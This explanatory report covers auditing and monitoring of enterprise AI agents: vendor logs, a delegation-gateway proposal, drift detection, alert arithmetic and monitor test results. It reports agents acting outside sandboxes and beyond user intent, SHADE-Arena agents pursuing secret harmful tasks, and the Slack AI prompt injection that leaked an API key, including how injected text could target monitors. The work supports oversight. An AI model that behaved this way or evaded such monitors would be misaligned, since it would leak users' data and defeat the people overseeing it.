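### What Claude Tag leaves behind

Harmonic Security's guide says that the Compliance API does not cover Claude Tag, but Anthropic's documentation (copy of 3 December 2026) says that Enterprise customers can read Claude Tag transcripts through it. The accounts differ because they date from different times.

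In July, Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done* listed four places to look, none of them a transcript: an audit page, the agent's memory files, the names attached to its actions, and the logs of connected services. In a late August copy of Anthropic's *List remote sessions*, the interface for cloud sessions covered only Cowork, and the FAQ still gave the same limit on 29 October. By 10 November, the Compliance API's documentation included Claude Tag. Harmonic Security's September statement was therefore correct at the time but is now out of date.

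Without a single log of every action, an administrator who investigates a discount that appeared in the sales channel has to combine several trails:

- The Slack thread shows the request and Claude's posts.
- The CRM's log shows what Claude's service account opened. If Claude used a member's personal connector, the entry is under that member's name.
- The Activity page lists scheduled tasks and the people who created them. It also leads to Claude's memory, where somebody may find the discount in a saved note.
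- On the Enterprise plan, the transcript contains the CRM search and its result.

Claude's code changes link back to the Slack thread they came from, so an investigator doesn't have to search for it. Anthropic's pages don't describe a similar link for CRM records.

The Activity page also offers an export of network events, the outgoing requests Claude made. It is a weak source on its own. In July it came as hourly files, left out traffic to MCP connectors and code repositories, and was available only to customers who had asked for it. Anthropic now calls the export "best effort" and warns that a missing entry doesn't mean Claude didn't make the request. If the CRM's log and the export differ, the CRM's log is the better evidence.

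Transcripts don't always identify the requester. Each Claude Tag session has a field for the person who started it, but Anthropic says this can be empty. Individual messages carry the sender's ID only when Anthropic can attribute them. Searching cloud sessions by the manager's user ID won't return Claude Tag sessions that belong to the agent, because the search filters by session owner. To find them, an administrator can list the sessions for the relevant dates and look for the manager in them.

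People can delete parts of this trail, sometimes without leaving a record. If someone removes a channel from Claude Tag in the admin settings, the company's Claude audit log records the deletion (Anthropic, copy of 4 December 2026). Deleting the channel in Slack also deletes the transcripts, but the audit log has no entry for it. Automatic deletion of old sessions, which an Enterprise customer can turn on, leaves no entry either. A company that needs the transcripts has to export them before they are deleted.

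If the manager edits or deletes their request in the Slack thread, the original stays in any transcript that already includes it.

### OpenAI's logs and Microsoft's audit records

As of 29 April 2026, OpenAI's compliance logs for workspace agents record changes to an agent, the start, completion or failure of each run, and the messages the agent writes. They also record when the agent requests and completes a connector call, uses a skill, or reads, writes or deletes something in its memory. The logs also cover triggers, which start an agent on a schedule or in response to an event.

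If the sales agent saved a customer's discount in March and repeated it in April, the memory events in the log should include both the write and the later read. The trigger events can show when someone added or changed the agent's schedule.

OpenAI delivers the logs as JSONL files, with one record per line. Each file covers about ten minutes, and OpenAI says it cannot be changed afterwards. OpenAI aims for 99% of events to appear in a file within 30 minutes, so in a workspace that produces 50,000 events a day, the target allows 500 to arrive later. If the agent calls the CRM at 10:03, the company will usually have the record by 10:33, which is soon enough for an investigation but too late to stop a task that takes two minutes.

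The system may also deliver an event more than once. OpenAI designed it this way so that a failed transfer doesn't lose data, and gives each event an ID so that customers can remove duplicates. If they don't, a report could count one email twice.

OpenAI's list of events doesn't include users' prompts or human approvals. These may be in the traces of individual runs, which customers can get through OpenAI's Compliance API. The API also provides a log of every change to each agent, which matters when investigating an incident because the agent's instructions may have changed since then.

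Microsoft keeps comparable records in Purview, its suite of compliance tools. In 2025, Purview's audit log recorded each use of Copilot. Each entry listed the user, the time, the application and the files Copilot had drawn on, and could identify the agent involved. The log did not include the text of prompts or answers. Microsoft stored that text in the user's mailbox, where compliance staff could search it with a separate tool.

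An administrator could search the audit log for the price agreements file to find everyone whose Copilot answers had drawn on it, but also needed the stored text to find out whether an answer revealed a price. A company that relies on these records should ask Copilot and each of its agents about a known test file, then check that the file's name appears in the log.

### The records side by side

| | Cowork telemetry | Cowork transcripts | Claude Tag transcripts | OpenAI workspace agent logs |
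|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of documentation | 21 and 24 November 2026 | 13 November 2026 | 13 November to 4 December 2026 | 29 April 2026 |
| Prompts | Text only with content capture | Yes | Yes | No event listed |
| Tool calls | Outcome; inputs only with content capture | Inputs and results | Inputs and results | Connector calls requested and completed |
| Files read | Connected folders; file paths only with content capture | Text, but no images or PDFs | Text only | No separate event listed |
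| Approvals | Yes, with the source of the decision | No field | No field | No event listed |
| Delay | Real-time stream | Usually minutes for sessions on users' computers | No figure given | 99% within 30 minutes |
| Main exclusions | No content from web, mobile or scheduled cloud sessions | Team plans; activity on the computer that never reaches Anthropic | Team plans; deleted channels | Offered for Enterprise and Edu plans |

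Cowork's telemetry records approvals, and its transcripts include the data the CRM returned. An Enterprise customer that wants to know who approved a change to a customer record and what the agent had read beforehand has to join the two. If it can set up only one at first, the transcripts are the better choice for investigations, because no telemetry setting in Cowork captures what a tool returned. A Team customer has only the telemetry, so it has to decide before an incident whether to turn on content capture.

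## Reconstructing what an agent did from the logs

A company can keep all of these records and still be unable to tell why its agent did something. Suppose a sales manager asks a shared agent for the quarterly summary, and a minute later an analyst asks it to update a pricing document. The next day, someone notices that the agent opened a confidential price agreement while it was working on both tasks. The agent's account had permission to open the file, and the file store logged the access, but the log entry doesn't show which task the access was for.

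If the agent opened the file for the analyst, the access was probably justified. If it opened the file for the summary, the company should check whether any prices ended up in Slack. If neither task called for the file, prompt injection is a serious possibility.

Mishra and Sharad argue in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (June 2026) that a better search of the same logs cannot, in general, settle such questions, because the logs leave out the one fact the company needs. Both work at Splunk, a part of Cisco that sells log-analysis software.

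### A proof that the logs are not enough

The argument describes an agent's work in terms of the following:

- Events, such as reading a file or posting a message.
- Causal links, which show that one event set off another. Traces supply most of these.
- Details of each event, such as the account, the action, the file, the time and the outcome.
- Delegations. A delegation is one grant of authority from a person or service to an agent, and here each of the two requests counts as one.
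- The assignment, which matches each event to the delegation that the agent was acting under.

Ordinary logs and traces contain the events, links and details. They don't contain the assignment, so an investigator has to infer it. Logging therefore works like a function F that takes everything about a run and returns only part of it:

F(events, links, details, delegations, assignment) = (events, links, details)

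The proof takes five steps:

1. Take any run with at least two events and two delegations, the manager's and the analyst's.
2. Pick a group of events, S, that contains at least one event and leaves out at least one. Assign S to the manager and the rest to the analyst.
3. Pick a different group, S′, in the same way. Make another assignment that gives S′ to the manager and the rest to the analyst.
4. The two assignments differ, because S and S′ differ.
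5. F drops the assignment, so it returns identical logs in both cases.

Anyone who has only the logs cannot tell which assignment is true. Mishra and Sharad illustrate this with six events in Drive (a file store), Slack and Confluence (a company wiki). The table adds invented files and people to their events:

| Event | Log entry | Trace | Possible assignment 1 | Possible assignment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
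| e1 | Drive: read the sales spreadsheet | A | Manager | Manager |
| e2 | Slack: read a discussion of prices | B | Analyst | Analyst |
| e3 | Drive: read the price agreement | A | Manager | Analyst |
| e4 | Confluence: read a page on large customers | B | Analyst | Manager |
| e5 | Slack: post a message | B | Analyst | Manager |
| e6 | Drive: write a document | A | Manager | Analyst |

The assignments differ on four of the six events, including the price agreement. Assignment 2 looks more natural because the manager wanted a post in Slack and the analyst wanted a change to a document. But the agent may have saved a draft of the summary in Drive and posted a question to the analyst in Slack, with both tasks still unfinished.

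Six events can be divided between two requests in 2⁶ = 64 ways, or 62 if each request led to at least one event. If an investigator assumes that each trace belongs to a single request, two possibilities remain, because trace A could be the manager's or the analyst's.

The paper's own version of the example contains a small mistake, because the two assignments it compares are the same. One assigns events by trace and the other by tool, with every Drive event going to one delegation, but trace A consists of exactly the three Drive events. The assignments in the table do differ, and the general proof doesn't depend on the example.

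The proof follows almost directly from the assumption that no detail in a log entry identifies the delegation behind it. Sometimes a detail does identify it. With delegated access, for example, the CRM's log may show the manager's name on one entry and the analyst's on another, which separates their requests. Names still don't separate two requests from the same manager. A token with an "act" claim doesn't either, because it identifies the person and the agent but not the task. When a shared agent uses one service account for everybody, the log doesn't even show the requester's name.

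The proof doesn't cover full session transcripts either, because they keep a request and the resulting tool calls together. It does apply to traces and the logs of connected systems, which are often all that an investigator has when a task crosses several vendors' products. Investigators can still use a SIEM rule or a language model to estimate the most likely assignment from these logs. The estimate may often be right, and it is good enough for deciding where to look first, but it is weak evidence for disciplining an employee.

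### Why session and trace numbers fall short

Putting a session number on every event and treating each session as one task works for a simple task that one agent finishes in one go. Agents often don't work that way, and Mishra and Sharad describe several ways a single request ends up under many session numbers.

If the CRM times out, the agent may retry later in a new session. It may also abandon one approach halfway through and start again. The manager's single request can therefore appear in the log as three sessions, one of which may consist entirely of failed searches.

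Parallel calls cause a similar problem for traces. A trace stays complete only if each program passes the trace number to the next. When an agent searches the CRM, the file store and Slack at the same time, each connector may start its own trace. All three searches run under the manager's authority, but no causal link connects them.

The gaps widen when an agent starts sub-agents to handle parts of a task. The sales agent might have an analysis agent on another platform identify customers who may leave, and that platform has its own session numbers. A flat list of sessions has no field to show that the sales agent's session started the analysis agent's.

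A trace can also combine actions that different people approved. If the sales agent's request sets off work that the analysis agent does under a separate authorisation, both agents' actions may share a trace. An investigator who treats the trace as one person's task would attribute some of the actions to the wrong person.

Some developers already add a delegation number to their telemetry as free text. OpenTelemetry can carry such a field, but it doesn't define who may issue the number, how it relates to the numbers of sub-agents, or what an empty field means. An empty field could mean that nobody delegated the action or that a connector dropped the number.

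### What the proposed gateway records

Mishra and Sharad propose recording the assignment while the agent works. A gateway, a program between the agent and its tools, writes an entry for every tool call. It doesn't have to read the prompts or the contents of the files. Each entry contains:

- A delegation identifier. The gateway issues it and ties it to a person or service that has authenticated.
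- A link to a parent delegation, if the agent has passed part of the work to another agent.
- A common name for the action. For instance, one system may call an operation "get" and another "download", but the gateway records both as "read".
- An explicit "unbound" or "unknown" mark if the tool call arrives without a delegation.

For the price agreement, a shortened entry could look like this. The field names come from the paper and the values are invented:

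```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-07T09:14:08Z",
  "event_id": "e3",
  "delegation_id": "del-52",
  "delegation_parent_id": "del-51",
  "principal": { "user_id": "analyst-07" },
  "agent": { "agent_id": "pricing-agent" },
  "tool": { "name": "drive" },
  "action": { "semantic": "read", "outcome": "success" },
  "resource": { "id": "price-agreement-north" }
}
```

The analyst's original request is `del-51`. The agent handed part of it to a pricing agent, which opened the file under `del-52`. To find everything that resulted from the analyst's request, an investigator searches for `del-51` and all its descendants. The search works across Drive, Slack and Confluence, however many traces the work produced.

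The gateway has to issue the identifiers, because if agents could choose their own, a compromised agent could log its actions under the manager's request. The gateway therefore treats labels from the agent as hints and uses its own record where the two conflict. An identifier that appears with two different people is a sign of tampering or a fault.

A company also has to decide how much one identifier covers. Mishra and Sharad define a delegation as a lasting grant, but their worked example treats a single instruction, to summarise the quarter's sales and write a memo, as a separate delegation. If a company issued one identifier for a manager's year-long permission to use the sales agent, the log would group a year of requests together. The company can answer the question about the price agreement only if the gateway issues a new identifier for each request.

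A dishonest employee could exploit narrow identifiers by splitting one suspicious task into several delegations. For example, the employee could ask the agent to read ten sensitive documents in ten separate requests, then to share the results in an eleventh. Each delegation looks harmless by itself, but an investigator can still find the pattern by searching for the person, because every log entry identifies both the person and the delegation.

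The record attributes actions to a delegation whether or not the person wanted them. If a prompt injection in a Slack message leads the agent to the price agreement, the entry will still show the analyst's identifier. The investigator learns which task the agent was working on and which other files it touched, but has to read the transcript to find out why it went to the agreement. The paper also suggests watching for delegations that spread to new kinds of data, a form of drift detection.

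The gateway logs only actions that pass through it, so if a developer connects the agent directly to the CRM, actions taken over that connection won't appear in the gateway's log. A company can reduce this risk by blocking every network route from the agent to its tools except the one through the gateway. It can also check the CRM's own log for entries missing from the gateway's.

The parent links may also stop where the company's own systems end. To continue them, a data supplier's agent would have to use a compatible gateway and pass on the identifier, and the customer can't impose that by itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* makes the general point that once several organisations run agents in a shared environment, none of them can control the whole system alone.

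### What the experiments measured

Mishra and Sharad generated artificial logs to test how badly investigators would do without delegation identifiers. The logs covered 10,000 users, 100,000 agents, a million files, a thousand code repositories and a hundred chat channels. Each delegation produced between 20 and 500 events, and 10% to 40% of users had at least two delegations. To imitate companies where some tools don't support tracing, they gave 60% to 80% of events a trace number.

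They ran three workflows 3,000 times each. In the first, an agent reads from several tools in parallel, then writes up the results. In the second, an agent starts sub-agents and passes authority to them. In the third, an agent fails, retries and changes its approach.

They then tried three methods of regrouping the events. The simplest groups events by trace number, or by session or task number where there is no trace. Another groups events that happened within 5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes of each other, and the paper reports results for whichever window worked best. The last, which according to the paper approximates current SIEM practice, combines traces, sessions and time windows with the names of the user, agent and tool.

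Recall is the share of a delegation's events that a method put in the right group. Ambiguity is the number of groupings that fit the logs, so 1 is the best score. The table gives the median, with 5th-percentile recall in brackets to show how the methods did on hard cases.

| | Traces | Time windows | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads: recall | 6% (3%) | 100% (79%) | 100% (100%) |
| Parallel reads: ambiguity | 1 | 169 | 1,543 |
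| Sub-agents: recall | 100% (50%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Sub-agents: ambiguity | 1 | 10,856 | 107,718 |
| Retries: recall | 4% (3%) | 100% (68%) | 100% (100%) |
| Retries: ambiguity | 1 | 130 | 1,107 |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's text disagrees with the table on two of them, attributing the ambiguity of 10,856 to traces and the 79% recall to the combined method. The table is the safer source, but the discrepancy makes the comparison between methods somewhat less reliable.

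Traces alone fail when an agent works in parallel or retries, because each delegation leaves many disconnected pieces in them. In the paper, a typical delegation left 35 pieces in the workflow with parallel reads and 55 in the one with retries. An investigator who found one piece would have no causal link to the rest.

The results for the other methods are harder to interpret, because the paper doesn't report precision, the share of events in a group that really belong there. A method that put every event of the day into one group would have perfect recall, but it would mix the manager's actions with everyone else's. The combined method's 100% recall could hide many wrongly attributed actions, and that kind of mistake gets innocent people blamed. The ambiguity scores can't replace precision, because a low score doesn't mean that the grouping is right. Traces get a perfect 1 for parallel reads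 while missing 94% of a typical delegation's events.

The experiment also provides little evidence about sub-agents. Each delegation in that workflow produced one connected trace, which Mishra and Sharad call a coincidence of their setup. The parent links are meant for sub-agents whose traces break apart, and the artificial logs didn't include that case.

The gateway's own method necessarily scores 100% recall and an ambiguity of 1, because the gateway's record of which delegation each event belongs to is also used as the correct answer. The score covers only events that pass through the gateway, about 80% of tool calls in the artificial logs. The paper acknowledges both points and says the aim was to measure how far the other methods fall short.

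The researchers also ran a small deployment in which agents made real tool calls, with 50 runs of each workflow and about 70,000 events. The average log entry grew from 341 to 588 bytes, or about 72%. The gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Searches ran about as fast as before but were much simpler to write. Rebuilding a task across several systems took one or two query steps instead of six to nine, and tracing authority through sub-agents took one or two instead of five to eight. The researchers counted these steps themselves and didn't report how long real investigators needed.

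The evidence supports adding a delegation identifier, which appears to add little overhead at this scale. It doesn't show how often investigators in real companies reach the wrong answer without one. The authors chose the rates of overlap and retrying to stress the older methods, and their employer sells software for searching logs. An independent test on a company's real logs would be more convincing.

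### Following one email through Microsoft's logs

Microsoft's logs have no delegation identifier of this kind, but an investigator can partly reconstruct what an agent did from the identifiers they do contain. Graeber works through a staged case from 8 May 2026 in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a post for the security company Red Canary. An agent had sent an email with the subject "Here is your invoice" to a finance chief at another company.

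1. The mail system's entry in Purview showed that the agent sent the email at 15:27:05 on behalf of a named user. It gave an internet address that belongs to Microsoft, which doesn't help to find where the request came from.
2. The entry also contained identifiers for the request and for the agent's token. Graeber used them to find the matching entry in the Microsoft Graph activity log, which records calls to the interface for Office data. It confirmed the call that sent the email and gave the request's true internet address.
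3. The token's identifier also led to an entry in Entra's sign-in log. This gave the agent's name and its blueprint, and showed that the agent was using the person's access.
4. Entra's audit log had a further entry from 15:06, when the user consented to let agents from that blueprint act for them.

Matching log entries by identifier is much safer than matching them by time. Two of the logs show the token being issued at 15:21:45, but the sign-in entry for the same token is timestamped exactly five minutes later. Someone who compared only the times could easily have mistaken these for separate events.

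A token's identifier still doesn't identify a particular delegation. If the user asked the agent for two things while the token was valid, both sets of actions could carry the same identifier, and a long task may need several tokens. Graeber could show whose access the agent used to send the email, but these logs don't contain the instruction that led to it.

What an investigator can learn about the person also depends on how the agent signed in. Graeber had to work out the sign-in type from a combination of fields, because Microsoft doesn't state it directly:

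| Agent's access | Entra sign-in log | Who the entry identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated access | Non-interactive user sign-ins | The agent and the person |
| Agent identity alone | Service principal sign-ins | The agent |
| User-like account | Non-interactive user sign-ins | The agent's user account and the agent identity behind it |

The sign-in log shows a person's name only when the agent used delegated access. For the other two types of access, the company has to look elsewhere to find out who made the request.

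Microsoft's FAQ (copy of 22 June 2026) says that the Graph activity log doesn't distinguish agent identities from other identity types, a gap Microsoft had already listed in April 2026 for the preview of Entra Agent ID. A request from an agent identity looks like one from an ordinary application, and a request from an agent's user account looks like one from a person. The log does contain the account's ID, so Microsoft tells customers to use it to look up the account's type in the sign-in log.

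The same FAQ seems to be out of date in saying that Entra's audit logs don't distinguish agents by default either. Microsoft's documentation for its cloud in China (copy of 3 September 2026) describes an `agentType` field in the audit log, which shows whether an account is an agent identity, a blueprint, an agent's user account or not an agent. Graeber's audit entry from May already contains this field, but his Graph entry from the same day doesn't.

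It is unclear whether Microsoft has fixed the Graph log since June, because the September page covers only the audit and sign-in logs. An administrator can check by having a known agent read a test file and looking at the resulting entry. If the type is missing, the company can compare the account IDs in the log with the list of agent IDs in its registry. It should keep dated copies of that list, because a deleted agent may no longer be on the current one.

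Even where the field exists, the company's tools may not use it. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic*, from March 2026, warns that existing monitoring rules and alerts don't recognise the new values.

The Graph log also takes a lot of storage. Microsoft estimated in April that it produces about 14 gibibytes a month in an organisation with 1,000 users and about 1,000 gibibytes in one with 100,000 users. A company that had dropped the log to save money could still have linked Graeber's email to its sign-in, since both entries contain the token's identifier, but it would have had no record of the exact call that sent the message.

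### Finding the requester in a shared channel

When the manager asks Claude Tag for customer records in a Slack channel, the CRM's log names the agent's service account. The manager's name is in Slack and perhaps in Anthropic's transcript. For an Enterprise customer, a search for the requester could go like this:

1. Take the time, the service account and the customer's ID from the CRM's log.
2. Work out which channels use that service account. If the company has given each channel its own CRM account, the answer is a single channel.
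3. List the agent's sessions around that time and search their tool calls for the customer's ID.
4. Open the Slack thread for the matching session and read the messages that came before the tool call.

The search can fail at several points. The transcript may have cut off the CRM result before the customer's record, or someone may have deleted the channel along with its transcripts. Two sessions may also have opened the same customer's record within seconds of each other.

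A company on the Team plan has no transcripts, so it has to match the CRM's entry to a Slack thread by time. The match is fairly safe if only one thread was active when the agent opened the record. If five were active, the company faces the problem in Mishra and Sharad's proof and has little besides the wording of the requests to identify the right thread.

For a scheduled task, the closest thing to a requester is the creator listed on the Activity page, who may since have forgotten about the task or moved to another team.

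Sometimes several people are behind an agent's action. The manager asks for a summary, the analyst adds "include the discounts", and a salesperson tells the agent to go ahead. All three contributed to the agent's decision to open the price agreements. The record that Mishra and Sharad propose has one field for the person behind a delegation, so it could name only one of them. For a shared channel, storing a link to the Slack thread and the message that set off each step would be more accurate.

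A company can't easily add this link itself, because Claude Tag's token doesn't include the requester's identity. Under the paper's rules, the company's gateway would have to record the requester as unknown. Anthropic is in a better position to supply the missing identifier, because its systems receive the Slack message and make the resulting tool call.

In the meantime, a company could tell the agent to put a link to the Slack thread in a notes field whenever it changes a customer record. This takes almost no effort and would save an investigator a lot of searching. It doesn't help with records that the agent only reads, and the agent could omit the link or get it wrong, so somebody still has to check any link against the thread.

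Before an incident occurs, administrators can test whether they can reconstruct what an agent did. Two colleagues give the agent overlapping tasks that involve the same customer, and a third, who hasn't seen the requests, tries to work out from the records who caused each entry in the CRM's log. If the third colleague can't do this for two recent tasks, the company should not expect to do it for a busy week three months ago.

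## What monitoring detects and what it misses

Monitoring should find problems by searching the agent's records for signs of them, whereas an investigator reconstructs a task after somebody has noticed a problem. Some failures are obvious in the records, but others look exactly like ordinary work.

### Five kinds of failure

| Failure | Example with the sales agent | What the records show | Most useful method |
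|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked or forbidden action | It tries to delete a customer record and the CRM refuses | A refusal, or a breach of a written rule | Rules |
| Unusual volume or a new kind of data | It reads 9,000 customer records in one night | A departure from earlier work | Statistical comparison |
| Permitted action that is wrong for the task | It posts a customer's discount in a company-wide channel | An ordinary action | A second model that reads the transcript |
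| Wrong answer with no unusual action | It merges two customers with the same name | Nothing unusual | A person who checks a sample |
| Activity outside logged channels | A salesperson's own agent does the work on a home laptop | Nothing, or an entry in the CRM alone | Comparison with other systems' logs |

A rule is a condition somebody writes in advance, such as "raise an alert if a sales agent deletes a customer record". Rules are fast and inexpensive to run, but they cover only the cases their author thought of. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* describes a shopping agent that sent its user an approval link before any credit card purchase. It bought her a bikini without approval because she had store credit, which the safeguard apparently didn't cover.

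A series of refusals is stronger evidence of a problem than a single one, since agents often try files that they turn out not to have access to. OpenAI writes that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit the limits of a sandbox, but that a newer model, which can work on one objective for a long time, often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. A company could therefore set up an alert for when an agent gets three refusals and then reaches the same data by another route.

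Statistical comparison doesn't require anyone to know in advance what to look for, but it does need a sensible baseline. If the sales agent reads 40 customer records on a normal day and 2,000 at the end of each quarter, an alert set at 100 will go off every quarter until somebody turns it off. The alert can also miss a slow leak. An agent that reads five extra records every working day can stay below the threshold and still read about 1,250 extra records in a year.

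Neither method can detect that a permitted action was wrong for the task, because that requires knowing what the requester asked for. A second language model can compare the request with the tool calls in the transcript and flag a discount that appears in the wrong channel. But transcripts omit some material, which the model can't check.

Wrong answers are harder still to detect. In another of Mint's examples, an agent organising a child's birthday party merged two guests with the same first name into one. No log would show anything odd, and the parent found the error because she checked the list. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that software mistakes are found quickly because a program can test the output, whereas checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner. Whoever checks the sales summaries also has to know the customers, or go back to the CRM and count again.

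Checking a random sample works well for finding common errors. If 1% of the agent's summaries contain a serious mistake, a person who checks 50 has about a 40% chance of finding at least one, and a person who checks 300 has about a 95% chance. Random checks are close to useless for catching rare disasters. If 10 out of 100,000 actions are harmful, a random sample of 300 will include one of them about 3% of the time.

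None of the four methods can detect activity outside the logged channels, because they all rely on logs from those channels. The company can only look for mismatches, such as requests in the CRM's own log that it can't attribute to any known agent or employee.

### Drift detection: the sales summary and the pay table

Mishra and Sharad describe a form of statistical comparison that needs only metadata, so nobody has to read prompts or files. It follows one delegation, here a single request, and records each new combination of tool, action, kind of data and sensitivity. They call the resulting set the envelope:

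Env(d) = {(tool, action, kind of data, sensitivity) for every event under delegation d}

Events under any sub-agent's delegation count too. The detector takes a starting envelope, Env₀, from the early part of the task. It raises a flag if both of these hold:

1. Env(d) contains a high-impact combination that is not in Env₀, such as reading restricted data or sharing something outside the company.
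2. The records contain no new approval that widens the task.

In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise fourth-quarter sales. The sensitivity labels below are invented.

| Step | Tool | Action | Kind of data | Sensitivity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | File store | Read | Sales figures | Internal | Part of Env₀ |
| 2 | CRM | Read | Customer segments | Confidential | Part of Env₀ |
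| 3 | File store | Read | Employee pay | Restricted | New and sensitive: flag |
| 4 | Slack | Share | Detailed breakdown | Restricted | New and sensitive: flag |

The agent may have had permission for every step. It might have opened the pay table to work out which sales team cost the most per sale, a reasonable question but not what the user asked for. An administrator looking only at the file store's log would see an authorised account reading a file. The flag depends on the delegation identifier, which links steps 1 to 4 to one request.

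A monitor that runs while the agent works raises the flag at step 3 before the agent has posted anything, whereas an overnight run may come after the whole channel has read the breakdown.

The method depends heavily on labels. If the pay table were an unlabelled spreadsheet in the sales folder, the detector would record it as another internal file from the file store, and step 3 would look just like step 1. A forgotten, overshared salary file is quite likely to be unlabelled, because a company that had labelled it would probably also have restricted it.

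If the agent opens the pay table first, restricted pay data becomes part of the baseline (Env₀) and later reads raise no flag. For a task that repeats every quarter, a company could avoid this by comparing each run with earlier runs that somebody has checked. The detector as sketched also looks for an approval after the envelope has grown, so a manager could clear the flag by approving the access after the agent has read the file. A company that wants approval beforehand has to check the order of events.

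The detector may also flag appropriate use of a new kind of data and miss misuse of a familiar kind. If the agent reads southern customers' records for a northern summary, the combination of tool, action and kind of data stays the same, so the detector finds nothing. Mishra and Sharad present drift as a way to bring changes to a reviewer's attention, and don't claim that it identifies their cause. Their experiments did not test the drift detector, so the idea is plausible but unproven.

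### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 actions a day, and 10 of them are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any monitor:

- True alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- False alerts: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- All alerts: about 1,009
- Share of alerts that are true: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

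A reviewer would go through about 112 alerts for each harmful action. At five minutes each, a day's alerts take 84 hours to read, which is full-time work for more than ten people. Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms in a row will start closing alerts without much thought, so the company will catch fewer harmful actions than the monitor's 90% detection rate suggests.

Catching more of the harmful actions barely reduces the share of alerts that are false. A monitor that caught every harmful action but had the same false alarm rate would produce 10 true alerts instead of 9, still among about a thousand false ones. For half of the original monitor's alerts to be true, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000.

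Ranking by severity makes the work manageable, at a price. Suppose the company sorts the 1,009 alerts by how much damage the action could do:

| Severity | Alerts | Harmful | Share reviewed | Alerts reviewed | Harmful actions found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: sensitive data shared widely, records deleted | 46 | 6 | All | 46 | 6 |
| Medium: records changed | 263 | 2 | 1 in 10 | 26 | 0.2 |
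| Low: ordinary data read | 700 | 1 | 1 in 50 | 14 | 0.02 |

The reviewers now read 86 alerts, which takes one person about seven hours. On average they find about six of the ten harmful actions instead of nine. For most companies this is worthwhile, since the actions they find are those that could do the most damage. But the ranking depends on the information the monitor has about the data. A confidential price agreement in an ordinary folder would count as low severity, so reviewers would have a 1 in 50 chance of reading an alert about it.

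Monitoring whole tasks rather than single actions can also reduce review time. If each task consists of 20 actions, the company has 5,000 tasks a day. If the ten harmful actions fall in ten different tasks and the monitor's rates stay the same, it produces 9 true alerts and about 50 false ones. Each alert takes longer to review, but even at 20 minutes each, the total is about 20 hours instead of 84. This works only if the monitor is as accurate on long transcripts as on single actions, and if the company can tell which actions belong to which task.

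The calculation is also a reason not to rely on human review to stop harm that happens quickly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of systems with many agents. If the company in the example doubled its use of agents, it would need twice as many reviewers to keep the same coverage, and each harmful action would still happen in seconds.

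### How monitors perform in tests

In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic reported error rates for the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier that allows or blocks the coding agent's actions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from real use. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

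At those rates, the company with 100,000 actions a day would get about 400 false alarms and 8 true ones. That is much better than the invented monitor, but 49 in 50 alerts would still be false. The 17% miss rate rests on few cases, and the true figure could reasonably be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It is still the more relevant of the two miss rates for an office, because artificial leaks tend to be recognisable as leaks, whereas an agent that oversteps while trying to finish its task looks much like one doing its job. Office work may also be harder to judge than coding, since it is often less clear what the requester would have allowed.

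In *SHADE-Arena* (2025), Kutasov and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task along with a harmful one to carry out secretly, and asked other models to pick out the harmful runs from the transcripts. The best monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Roughly, if it read one harmful and one harmless transcript, it would rate the harmful one as more suspicious 87% of the time. That is useful for deciding which transcripts a person should read first, but far from the precision a company needs when one action in 10,000 is harmful. Newer models have since surpassed both the agents and the monitors in this test, and it isn't obvious whether agents or monitors have improved more.

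OpenAI tested its monitor for long-running agents by replaying a small set of internal environments in which the model had previously misbehaved. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI said the new controls caught far more of that misbehaviour. Replaying known failures is a sensible way to check that old problems won't recur, but it gives little evidence about problems nobody has seen yet. It also can't show how often the monitor will interrupt harmless work, because the set consists of past failures. In the released product, the monitor can pause a session, and the user then decides whether the model should continue.

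A company can measure its own monitor in much the same way. It could plant 50 harmless imitations of bad behaviour, such as an agent opening a dummy pay table, among a week's real tasks and count how many the monitor flags. It would also have to check a sample of the other alerts to estimate the false alarm rate. A vendor's figures can't replace these measurements because they come from a different mix of tasks.

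### Prompt injection as a detection problem

A prompt injection can lead to any of the first four kinds of failure, so there is no single trace to look for. A company can look for the injected text or for what the agent does after reading it.

Malicious instructions are difficult to recognise because office documents are full of ordinary ones. "Please include the full price list in your reply" is a normal sentence in a customer's email, and becomes an attack only if the agent obeys it when the manager wanted something else. An attacker can also reword the text as often as they like until it gets past a scanner. If the instruction is in a PDF, a reviewer who relies on Cowork's transcripts won't see it, because the transcripts leave out PDFs.

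The actions in an attack may look just as ordinary. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* describes an attack on Slack's AI assistant that the security company PromptArmor published in August 2024. An employee posts an instruction in a public channel that has no other members. A colleague later asks the assistant for an API key they saved in a private channel. The assistant's search finds both messages, and it follows the planted instruction by replying with a fake error message and a link that contains the key. Clicking the link sends the key to the attacker.

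In this attack, the assistant reads only messages that the colleague is allowed to read and replies only to the colleague, so a rule against forbidden actions does not flag it. A second model monitoring the whole exchange might flag that a request for a key ended in a link to an unknown website, but it would also read the planted instruction, and a careful attacker could add a line aimed at it. Slack patched an issue with its assistant the day after PromptArmor's post, but did not confirm that it was the issue PromptArmor had described. Slack said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

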